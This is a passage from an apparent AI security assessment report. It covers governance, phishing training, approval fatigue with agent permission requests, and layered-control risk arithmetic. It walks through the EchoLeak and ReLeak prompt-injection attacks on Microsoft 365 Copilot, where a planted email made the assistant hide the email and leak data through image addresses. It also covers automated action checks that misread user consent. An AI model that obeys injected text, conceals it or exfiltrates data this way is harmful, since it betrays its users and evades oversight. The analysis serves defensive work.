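| State of AI policies | Early adoption of AI agents | Has tested AI for security work |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 46% | 70% |
| Partial guidelines | 25% | 43% |
| Still in development | 12% | 39% |

Of the organisations with comprehensive policies, 65% were also training staff on AI tools. These differences are sizeable, and chance is unlikely to explain them all. However, adopting agents early is a business choice that gives attackers more targets, and testing AI for security work is an activity, so neither is a security outcome. A company with a long AI policy and forty badly restricted agents would count as a success in the first column.

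Calling governance a "predictor" also overstates what a single survey can show. Respondents described their policies and their progress at the same time, so companies may have written the policies because they had already started using agents. Large companies with big budgets probably have more policies and more progress. The announcement doesn't compare governance with company size or spending, so it doesn't justify the word "strongest". IBM's annual study of data breaches at least starts from companies that have had a breach.

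Although 70% of respondents said their leaders were moderately or fully aware of AI's security implications, 73% were neutral or unconfident about their organisation's ability to carry out a security strategy for it.

### Symbolic adoption in American hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known test of whether security measures work when organisations adopt them mainly for show. Their paper, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 recorded breaches, or about one a year for every 50 hospitals. US law required all the hospitals to protect patient data but left them a good deal of choice about how.

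The researchers distinguished substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a security practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which the practice is mainly for show. Across all the hospitals, those that bought more security technology did not have fewer breaches, as the researchers had expected they would. Security spending reduced breaches over time only among the hospitals classed as substantive adopters, while the likelihood of a breach rose among the symbolic adopters.

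The researchers inferred whether hospital staff used the technology and did not visit to check, which weakens this finding as evidence that compliance on paper is worthless. They assumed that hospitals fell into two hidden groups whose breach rates changed differently over the years, and used a statistical model to estimate each hospital's group from traits such as age, size and ownership. They then named the groups on the basis of organisational theory. Hospitals in the group they called symbolic were older, smaller, for-profit or faith-based, belonged to smaller health systems and were slower to adopt new IT.

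A small, old hospital with two IT staff might follow the same path without adopting anything just for show. Because breach patterns helped define the groups, the difference in breaches between them is not independent evidence of what caused it. The researchers had expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but the model put non-teaching hospitals in that group instead.

Emily Block, one of the researchers, said in the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018) that symbolic adopters had fewer breaches than hospitals that took security more seriously. This can be consistent with the earlier finding if the symbolic adopters started with a lower breach rate and the serious hospitals needed years to benefit from their investment. In the University of Notre Dame's *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals,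 study shows*, lead researcher Corey Angst also stressed this delay. Detection may also play a part, since a hospital that watches its systems closely will find breaches that another would miss.

There is some evidence that it matters who makes the decisions. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) cites a 2020 study by Liu and co-authors to support the view that centralised IT governance helps prevent breaches. Centralised governance would also have stopped two people from separately extending the hardship assistant's access to the billing system.

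### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations for five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access control and malware protection. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, published in October 2024, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance, and concluded that the scheme was working.

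Insurance claims are a real outcome, which makes this better evidence than any survey of readiness. But organisations choose whether to apply, and those with certificates are unlikely to be typical. The Record reported just over 31,000 certificates in a country with more than 5 million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose careful companies have a 0.2% chance of making a claim in a given year and careless ones 2%. The certificate has no effect, but only careful companies apply for it. If one in ten of the companies without a certificate is careful too, their claim rate is

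0.1 × 0.2% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.82%

Certified companies could claim at a rate of 0.2%, 89% lower than uncertified companies, even if certification had no effect. But this assumes a tenfold difference between careful and careless companies, which is large, so selection probably accounts for less than the whole 92%, though it could account for most of it.

An earlier figure of 80% compared organisations with the same insurance policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). That controls for what the insurance covers, but not for how careful the policyholders are. CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, also notes that many certificates come with free insurance. Some holders may forget they have it and never claim, which would make the scheme look more effective than it is. Some government contracts also require the certificate,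 and the companies that win them may be more attractive targets, which would have the opposite effect.

The official evaluation doesn't settle the question, because much of its evidence is opinion. The UK government received 606 responses to its survey of current and former certificate holders, interviewed 33 of them and ran a comparison survey. It found, for example, that 80% agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common attack. Better evidence would come from following the insurance claims of organisations that let their certificates lapse, or from offering free certification to randomly chosen small companies and comparing their claims with those of the rest.

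### Compliance as a minimum

Despite these doubts, Cyber Essentials is a reasonable argument for compliance as a minimum. Its five controls are specific, and there are independent reasons to think they work, including the insurers' findings on hardening and patching. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the designers meant the scheme to counter one threat, an attack from the internet with publicly known tools. They considered many more controls but kept to five, partly because each addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive.

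Outside requirements also affect what people inside a company can get done. A security manager who has spent three years asking for encryption may get it within a month when a large customer demands a certificate. Rules with penalties also make false claims costly, as they did for MORSECORP.

The argument against compliance assessments is that assessors check what is easiest to check, which is documents. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the AI Act's security article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could truthfully answer yes after testing its system against a fixed list of old attacks. Most of the prompt injection defences that later failed against adaptive attackers had done well on such tests. The paperwork also takes time, often from the few people who would otherwise be restricting accounts and reading logs.

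How far each side is right depends on the control. For patching or encryption, people know what works and an auditor can confirm it, so a compulsory minimum should reduce harm even at companies that resent it. Prompt injection has no reliable fix, so a rule can instead require limits on what an agent may do, or require "appropriate" measures and documentation of them.

A broadband company can use three simple tests to check whether its compliance measures work in practice. First, a tester emails the mailbox for customers in financial hardship, hiding an instruction to forward a customer's file, and checks whether the AI assistant that reads it is able to send anything. Next, she calls the person named in the incident plan on a Sunday to see whether they answer. Finally, she tries the old password for a tool the company withdrew last year to see whether it still works.

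## Human factors

The human factors dimension covers how people's knowledge, incentives and workload affect the security of AI systems. For example, a phone call on a Sunday can test whether a person will do what the incident plan expects.

Suppose a clerk on the broadband company's hardship team pastes a customer's email into a free chatbot. She may not know that the chatbot's provider keeps the text, in which case a training course would help. It wouldn't help if she knows but has a target of 60 replies a day and no faster way to reach it, or if she clicked past a warning because she sees dozens a day and no longer reads them.

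People affect AI security as staff who use AI tools, engineers who build with them, reviewers who approve an agent's actions, and targets of deception. One employee can have all four roles in a day, but each role has its own typical mistakes and remedies.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

Staff usually turn to shadow AI because the approved tools are slow, unavailable or unsuited to the task, according to *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026). The paper's main concern is personal accounts. When an employee logs in to a chatbot with her private email address, the company can't tell what she shares, how long the provider keeps it or whether the chatbot's answer influenced a decision about a customer.

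The best-known leak of this kind happened at Samsung in 2023, although the company's semiconductor division had begun allowing staff to use ChatGPT that March. Within about three weeks, according to Korean press reports, engineers had twice pasted confidential source code into it, and another employee had submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. They were trying to fix bugs and save time. Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices in May and announced its own model in November.

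A ban doesn't remove the reason people wanted the tool. The engineers would still have had bugs to fix, and they could have used the tool on personal phones, which the company doesn't control. Bello and Hastings warn that a ban without a usable alternative tends to make people hide experiments that were previously visible. They base this on earlier research into unapproved technology and don't measure how often it happens. Someone who has broken a ban also has a reason to keep quiet about a mistake, so the security team may learn of a leak late or never.

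Reliable figures on shadow AI use are scarce, even for 2026, because most of it happens outside company logs. Surveys may understate it because they ask people to admit to breaking a rule. Bello and Hastings reviewed 24 studies of the risks and found that 14 examined data exposure, but that count doesn't measure what staff do. Their estimates of how much each safeguard helps come from a simulation.

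Technical controls can catch some use of unapproved chatbots. Data loss prevention software inspects text as it leaves a work computer and can block it or require the user to give a reason. A web gateway can block particular chatbots. Restricting access to files reduces what employees can paste. None of these controls stops a clerk from photographing her screen with her own phone, so the company also needs an approved assistant that is at least as convenient as the free chatbots.

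### Engineers who build AI systems

Two surveys give mixed evidence on whether engineers who know more about security build safer systems. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. While 82% said they knew about machine learning, only 34.5% said they knew about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning.

The 40 people who said they knew about such attacks were more worried about them than the other respondents. They also reported more protective measures at their organisations, such as documentation and incident response plans, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0024). However, the survey relied on people's own accounts of what they knew and what their organisations did. Knowledge of attacks also may not explain these differences, since people at a company that takes attacks seriously are likely to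 learn about them there.

In the later survey, of 271 practitioners in 2023, Grosse and colleagues compared seven characteristics of the respondents and their companies with eight practices, including whether outsiders could reach the training data, how many queries they could send to the model, and how much data came from public sources. Neither knowledge of security nor knowledge of AI security correlated significantly with any of the eight. General knowledge of AI did correlate with using less public data (−0.23), which matters for security because public data is easier to poison.

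This doesn't show that security knowledge is useless. The researchers made 56 comparisons, so they set a strict threshold for significance to avoid being misled by chance:

0.05 ÷ 56 ≈ 0.0009

In a sample of this size, a correlation has to be about 0.2 or stronger to pass that threshold, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Many of the practices also depend on the product's purpose. For example, a company that sells a public chatbot has to let strangers query it, even if its engineers know a lot about model extraction.

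Grosse and colleagues conclude that better security will require regulation, because security doesn't seem to be a main influence on these choices. A company can also build the safe choice into its systems. If its servers reject any model that isn't in the approved registry, an engineer doesn't need to know how a malicious pickle file works.

Incentives matter for this group too. One respondent to the 2022 survey said that workers labelling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. This was one of only two poisoning attacks that respondents said they had encountered, and a course on AI security is unlikely to have prevented it.

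### People who approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask a person for permission before they run a command, send a message or delete a file. Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. A reviewer may also read a bad request and approve it anyway because the agent is usually right. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily.

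Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Testing whether users are paying attention requires planting a dangerous request and seeing whether they approve it.

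Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode, in which a language model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

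The testers were not working on their own code, and people protecting a real project might be more careful. Testers who click through requests quickly may also reach the fiftieth request sooner, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

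In an earlier test on 52 risky actions from real sessions, auto mode's check missed 17%. In most of these cases, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the check might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic said switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

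Few people seem to read permission requests that carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline said, "I'm not going to read anything." A third of those who answered the survey's permission questions said they had become less careful over time.

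Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic took these figures from usage records, so they are more reliable than survey answers.

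Turning off approvals can have serious results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

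### Asking less often about more important actions

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people think harder about a plan, although they may reject one because they prefer another approach. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it.

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by how much harm they could do. The agent can read files and search without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because the user can review and undo those edits. An automated check examines most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

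Another option is to let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. It also notes that most products show the user only the raw command when an agent asks to run one, and that the most informative displays, such as a preview of file changes, appear with other kinds of request.

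Salerno and colleagues recommend showing users what an action will change and whether they can undo it. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference, because a tired user may approve the same thing ten times without wanting it.

Asking users fewer questions doesn't always help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or rejected every action. A second group decided only on actions that a language model referred to them. Before the day began, people in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as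 spending money.

| | Person decides every action | Model refers some actions | Person sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the system had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited some people directly into the rules group after the random assignment. Some of the actions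 were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport, which nearly everyone allowed.

The "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to notice them. The broadband company could use the same idea for an agent that handles billing. The agent could read bills and draft replies without asking, but it would need a person's approval for any refund over £50 and would have no way to change a customer's bank details. A reviewer who sees ten large refunds a day is more likely to read each one than a reviewer who sees 300 requests of every kind.

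Attackers may try to wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary, according to Google DeepMind work described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The Consensus also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step, so a company that counts only approvals could underestimate how closely they supervise the agent.

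### People whom attackers deceive

Phishing means sending someone a deceptive message to get them to reveal a password, open a harmful link or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to a particular person, which used to take an attacker time and skill. Language models can now research the target and write the message.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested this on 101 people, divided into four groups.

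| Emails | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing emails, not personalised | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The groups were small, and if each had about 25 people, the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can write much more effective phishing emails than generic ones, but weak evidence that it exactly matches human experts. A study of 9,000 people at a university supports the comparison with experts. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in this study, AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

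The speed of AI may matter more than the quality of the messages it writes. *SoK*, a separate review of AI-written phishing, reports that attackers can produce personalised messages 96% faster with AI. An attacker who once had time to research only a finance director can now research everyone in the department.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written phishing emails with real ones from a database of reported phishing. The AI emails scored 75% to 92% for personalisation and the real ones 8.6%. However, the scores came from language models and measured how personal the emails seemed, not whether anyone clicked. Some of the real emails may also have been written with AI.

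Language models can help defenders too. In the experiment with 101 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of the phishing emails with few false alarms. But *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation* reports that other researchers found existing filters couldn't cope with attacks that AI agents had reworded. Some messages will therefore reach employees, and most companies rely on training to deal with them.

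### The hospital trial of phishing training

The best evidence on phishing training comes from a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The trial sent ten different simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023, and Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed it in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025).

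The trial had a control group and four training groups. People in the control group who clicked a link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other groups saw one of four kinds of training: general advice, a general interactive exercise, advice about the email they had just fallen for, or an interactive exercise about that email.

Training lowered the average failure rate by only about two percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since the least convincing fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and the most convincing fooled more than 30%. More than half of the employees clicked at least once during the trial. All staff took a yearly security course, but those who had completed it recently were no less likely to click.

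Most employees received no training in a given month, because only those who clicked on a phishing email were shown it. Over half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of all sessions. Those who finished interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on later phishing emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

A reduction of two percentage points gives a company little protection, because an attacker may need only one click. Suppose an attacker emails 50 employees, who each have an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one does is

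1 − 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

If training cuts each person's chance to 8%, the attacker still succeeds 98.5% of the time.

Other controlled trials support this result. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 company employees in which training had no benefit and may have done harm. A later study by some of the same researchers found a small improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well. Laboratory studies have had more positive results, perhaps because participants are paying attention. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations found fewer incidents at those whose staff spent more time on training, but these organisations probably invest in other security measures too.

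The headline of UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* slightly overstates the result, because the trial did find a small benefit. The trial also took place in one organisation and measured how often staff clicked. Training might be more useful for getting staff to report suspicious emails quickly, so that the security team can delete the remaining copies before others open them.

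### Controls that don't depend on vigilance

Phishing-resistant login protects employees even when a fake page fools them. With a passkey or a physical security key, an employee's device holds a secret that she never sees or types. When she logs in, the browser sends the site's real address to the device, which responds only if she has registered a key there. A lookalike site has a different address, so the device does not respond. One-time codes are weaker because she can type them into the fake page.

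Protecting the login does not protect what happens afterwards. In the October attack on LiteLLM, for example, a stolen token let the attacker skip the login check. Helpful support staff can also undo the protection by resetting an account for a caller who sounds like its owner.

Call-back checks protect payments in a similar way. If an email asks the broadband company to send a supplier's money to a new bank account, an employee calls the supplier on a number the company already had on file. She doesn't have to judge whether the email, or the voice on a follow-up call, is real. A busy employee may skip the call, so the payment software should hold the money until a second employee confirms that it was made.

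The case for both controls is based mainly on how they work rather than on trials like the hospital's. But they require much less from people, and better-written phishing doesn't weaken them the way it weakens training.

### Management commitment

Managers affect information security through the deadlines they set and the tools they pay for. *Driving Information Security Excellence in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 423 employees in industries that depend on technology or sensitive information. Management commitment was associated with more formal security management and a climate in which people felt safe reporting problems. Employee involvement was the main factor behind active measures such as searching for hidden intruders, and it was also associated with a safer climate for reporting. A safer climate was associated with greater awareness of AI security.

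The researchers used structural equation modelling, a method that tests whether the correlations between answers fit a proposed chain of causes. Other chains may fit equally well. For example, staff who know a lot about security might notice more of what their managers do. Each respondent rated their managers, their workplace and their own awareness, so a generally satisfied employee might give high marks to all three. The survey measured awareness rather than security outcomes, so it can't show that committed managers have fewer breaches.

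The link with reporting is still plausible. The hardship clerk may not report pasting a customer's email into a chatbot if she expects a reprimand rather than help. If she doesn't report it, the company may miss the chance to ask the provider to delete the text and to find out why she didn't use the approved tool.

Managers' own reports are a poor measure of commitment. *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a SANS survey in which half of 57 security leaders said they had a formal AI governance programme. But 44% said they were in the early stages of writing a policy, and some gave both answers. In the same survey, 73% said AI had changed their training requirements, up from 51% a year earlier. Spending on an approved assistant, or giving reviewers fewer requests and more time, would be better evidence of commitment than another training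 course.

### Whether people need a dimension of their own

There is a good argument for dividing human factors among the other four dimensions, because they contain most of the remedies. Governance provides the approved assistant, data controls limit what staff can paste, model controls check an agent's actions, and infrastructure provides the passkeys. A separate dimension may also encourage companies to buy training and count completed courses. The hospital could have scored highly by that measure with a programme that barely changed how often people clicked.

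The argument for making people a separate dimension is that assessments of the other four can easily miss what people do. An assessor who checks that an agent asks for approval will record the control as present, even if reviewers catch only one dangerous command in seven.

On balance, human factors deserve a dimension of their own, as long as the score is based on behaviour. The broadband company could plant a harmless but clearly wrong refund among the agent's requests each month and record how often reviewers reject it. It could also measure how soon someone reports a simulated phishing email. If the company isn't willing to measure what people do, a separate score will mostly reflect how much training it bought, and the company would do better to leave the score out.

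## How weakness in one dimension affects the others

Weaknesses in the five dimensions can combine in an attack, which separate scores for each dimension don't show. EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved all five. Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's questions by searching the email, files and chats that she can read.

### The EchoLeak attack

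Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found the EchoLeak flaw and built a working attack. Ravia (2025) explains the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

The attack started with an email from outside the company. Its instructions read as a request to the recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter let it through. The email also covered several common office subjects, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it.

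Nothing happened until an employee asked Copilot about one of those subjects. Copilot then gave the model the email along with the company's documents, and the model followed the email's instructions. It put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image in its answer. An attacker couldn't log in to Copilot but could use this method to reach the employee's whole conversation with it and anything it had fetched from her mailbox, files and chats.

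The attacker still had to get the data out of the company. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites from its answers, but it failed to detect links written in one particular format. Browsers load images automatically, and a request for an image sends its full address, including any data in it. Microsoft had limited these requests to a list of approved addresses, but a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch content from any address, so it passed the data to the attacker's server.

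Researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to click a link or open the email. She would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and needed five months in all. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, said this was a long time for such a flaw, and that it was partly due to the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs waited for the full repair before publishing its findings on 11 June.

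Nobody has reported evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft said Aim reported the flaw early enough for it to be fixed before customers were affected, and Aim Labs knew of no victims. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, includes a June 2025 entry from the US government's cybersecurity agency that lists exploitation as "none". But outsiders can't check Microsoft's logs, and victims would have seen few signs of an attack. EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, was a demonstration against a real product rather than a known theft.

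The repair closed one route but left the underlying weakness. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which the same team, now part of Cato Networks, announced in December 2026. Each again started with an email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no case where anyone had used them in a real attack.

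### EchoLeak in each dimension

| Dimension | Weakness in EchoLeak | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Copilot combined a stranger's email with internal documents | Keeping outside email out of answers about internal matters |
| Model | The filter missed the email and the model obeyed it | Better filtering and training, without a guarantee |
| Infrastructure | An approved service forwarded requests to any address | Removing that service from the approved list |
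| Governance | Microsoft took time to bring in the right teams | A named owner for flaws of this kind |
| Human factors | The employee saw no sign of an attack | Asking her before Copilot contacted an outside address |

Customers could do little about most of these weaknesses. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Staff training would not have made customers any safer either. Microsoft (2025) points out that companies can label sensitive files and restrict which of them Copilot uses. Restricting Copilot's access would have reduced what an attacker could steal, but it would not have stopped the attack.

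### When every control has to fail, and when one gap is enough

An attack like EchoLeak needs private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, as Willison (2025) observes. A company that removes any one of these prevents the theft. The attacker also has to get past every filter on the way. If the controls fail independently with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the attacker's chance of success is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

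Suppose a company has one control in each of the five dimensions, and each has a 10% chance of failing. An attacker who has to defeat all five succeeds with a probability of

0.1⁵ = 0.00001 = 0.001%

Other threats need only one gap. A thief who wants the broadband company's hardship records might find them in an exposed storage area or extract them from a fine-tuned model. An old credential might still open the database. A supplier might have kept copies because its contract didn't require deletion, or a clerk might have pasted records into a chatbot that later leaked them. These weaknesses belong to five different dimensions, and any one of them is enough. The company is safe only if every control holds, so the chance of a compromise is

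1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With five independent 10% chances, this comes to

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Now suppose the company works hard on four dimensions and cuts their chances of failure to 1% each, but neglects the fifth. The chance of a compromise is still

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.9 ≈ 13.5%

Most of the total risk comes from the neglected dimension, which would leave a 10% risk even if the other four were perfect. Halving its chance of failure would reduce the total to 8.7%, while halving one of the 1% chances would reduce it only to 13.1%. If an attacker has to defeat all five controls, halving any one control's chance of failure halves the total risk.

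Most real threats mix the two structures. Several routes lead to the same data, each with its own series of controls. If an injected email has to get past three controls that each fail 10% of the time, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. If an old credential faces only one such control, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.999 × 0.9, or about 10.1%. A fourth control against injected emails would lower the total only to about 10.0%.

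### Shared causes of failure

These calculations assume that one control's failure doesn't make another's more likely, which is often untrue. In the October attack on LiteLLM, one stolen token gave the attacker control of the code and the power to switch off the approval rule that protected it. Losing the person responsible for controls can do similar damage. If the manager responsible for the hardship assistant leaves and nobody replaces her, the permission reviews stop, alerts go unread and the supplier's warning about a breach goes to a mailbox nobody checks. All three controls depended on one person, though an assessor may have counted them as separate.

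*SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered AI safeguards, includes a simple model of this problem. Let γ (gamma) be the chance of an event that could defeat every control at once. If the controls otherwise fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is at most

γ + (1 − γ) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker gets an administrator's password and can turn off all five controls. The attacker's chance of success then rises from 0.001% to about 1%, a thousandfold increase. Adding more controls that the same password can turn off makes almost no difference. The company would do better to protect the password or put one control under a different administrator.

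When any one gap is enough for a breach, a shared cause can make failures less likely but much worse. If five controls each had a 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failing would be 41% if they failed independently, but only 10% if they always failed together. In the second case, though, the company would lose its monitoring at the same moment as its access controls.

Controls can also fail together because they have similar blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. People with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found the same pattern in AI checks on agents' actions, where two language models shared many of their misses. A language model and a set of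 fixed rules failed almost independently. Yang's test had no attacker who adapted to the checks, so even the model and rules together may do worse in practice.

A fixed failure rate is misleading when the attacker is determined. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot and looked for a way past each barrier in turn. Multiplying the barriers' ordinary failure rates would have badly underestimated the risk from this team.

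Microsoft prefers fixed rules to filters where possible, because a rule can guarantee that a particular attack will fail. This is sound, but the guarantee depends on the rule being correct. The list of approved addresses in EchoLeak was also a fixed rule, and one unsuitable entry allowed the attack to succeed.

### What this means for scoring

The average level across the dimensions measures security well against some threats, while the lowest level is a better measure for others. To see why, suppose that a dimension at level 1 has a 50% chance of failing and that each further level halves this chance, a rate invented for illustration. The table also assumes that failures are independent.

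| Company | Levels in the five dimensions | Average | Lowest | Risk if all five must fail | Risk if one gap is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.003% | 49% |
| B | 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.003% | 79% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 0.00005% | 56% |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.1% | 97% |

If an attacker has to defeat all five dimensions, the average level is a good guide to risk. A and B have the same average and the same risk, because each extra level halves the risk whichever dimension the company adds it to. The lowest level is a poor guide here, since C's is lower than A's even though C is far safer.

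When a threat needs only one gap, the average level is misleading. C has a higher average than A but also a higher risk, and the lowest level ranks them correctly. The lowest level is still a rough measure, because it is the same for B, C and D, whose risks range from 56% to 97%. The SANS cap, which ties the overall stage to the weakest pillar, therefore suits threats that need only one gap but can underrate a company with several strong layers.

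Neither measure suits every threat, because many threats involve only some of the dimensions. Poor protection for model weights lowers both scores, but it doesn't matter to a company that has no weights. A single overall score also can't show which controls lie on the same attack route.

An assessor can avoid this by scoring one threat at a time. An attacker's chance of defeating every control on a route can't be higher than the chance of defeating the strongest one alone, even if the failures have a shared cause. So the assessor can cautiously rate each route at the level of its strongest control, and the overall protection against the threat at the level of the weakest route.

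In the hardship records example, the injected email route has a filter at level 2, mailbox permissions at level 4 and a block on outgoing mail at level 3, so it gets a 4. The old credential route has expiry dates at level 1 and login monitoring at level 2, so it gets a 2. The company is therefore at level 2 against this threat. A better injection filter wouldn't change that, but raising credential expiry to level 3 would. Like any comparison of lowest levels, the method works only if a level means roughly the same in every category. It can also miss a route that nobody has thought of, such as a Teams service, which few assessors before 2025 would have listed as a way for data to leave Copilot.

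### Trade-offs between dimensions

Strengthening one dimension can weaken another. Reddy and Gujral advise companies to log prompts, the sources the assistant retrieves and outgoing requests while protecting privacy, but these two aims conflict. In June 2025, a Copilot customer who wanted to check whether anyone had used EchoLeak since January would have needed five months of logs. For the hardship assistant, such logs would contain five months of customers' illnesses and debts, and an intruder who copied them might learn more than from any single injected email.

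The company could keep the full text for 30 days and a shorter record for a year that lists only the names of the documents retrieved and the sites contacted. This reduces the harm from a leak but also discards clues. In EchoLeak, the shorter record would have shown a harmless-looking request to a Microsoft service. It would have omitted the rest of the address, which contained the stolen data and the evidence of theft.

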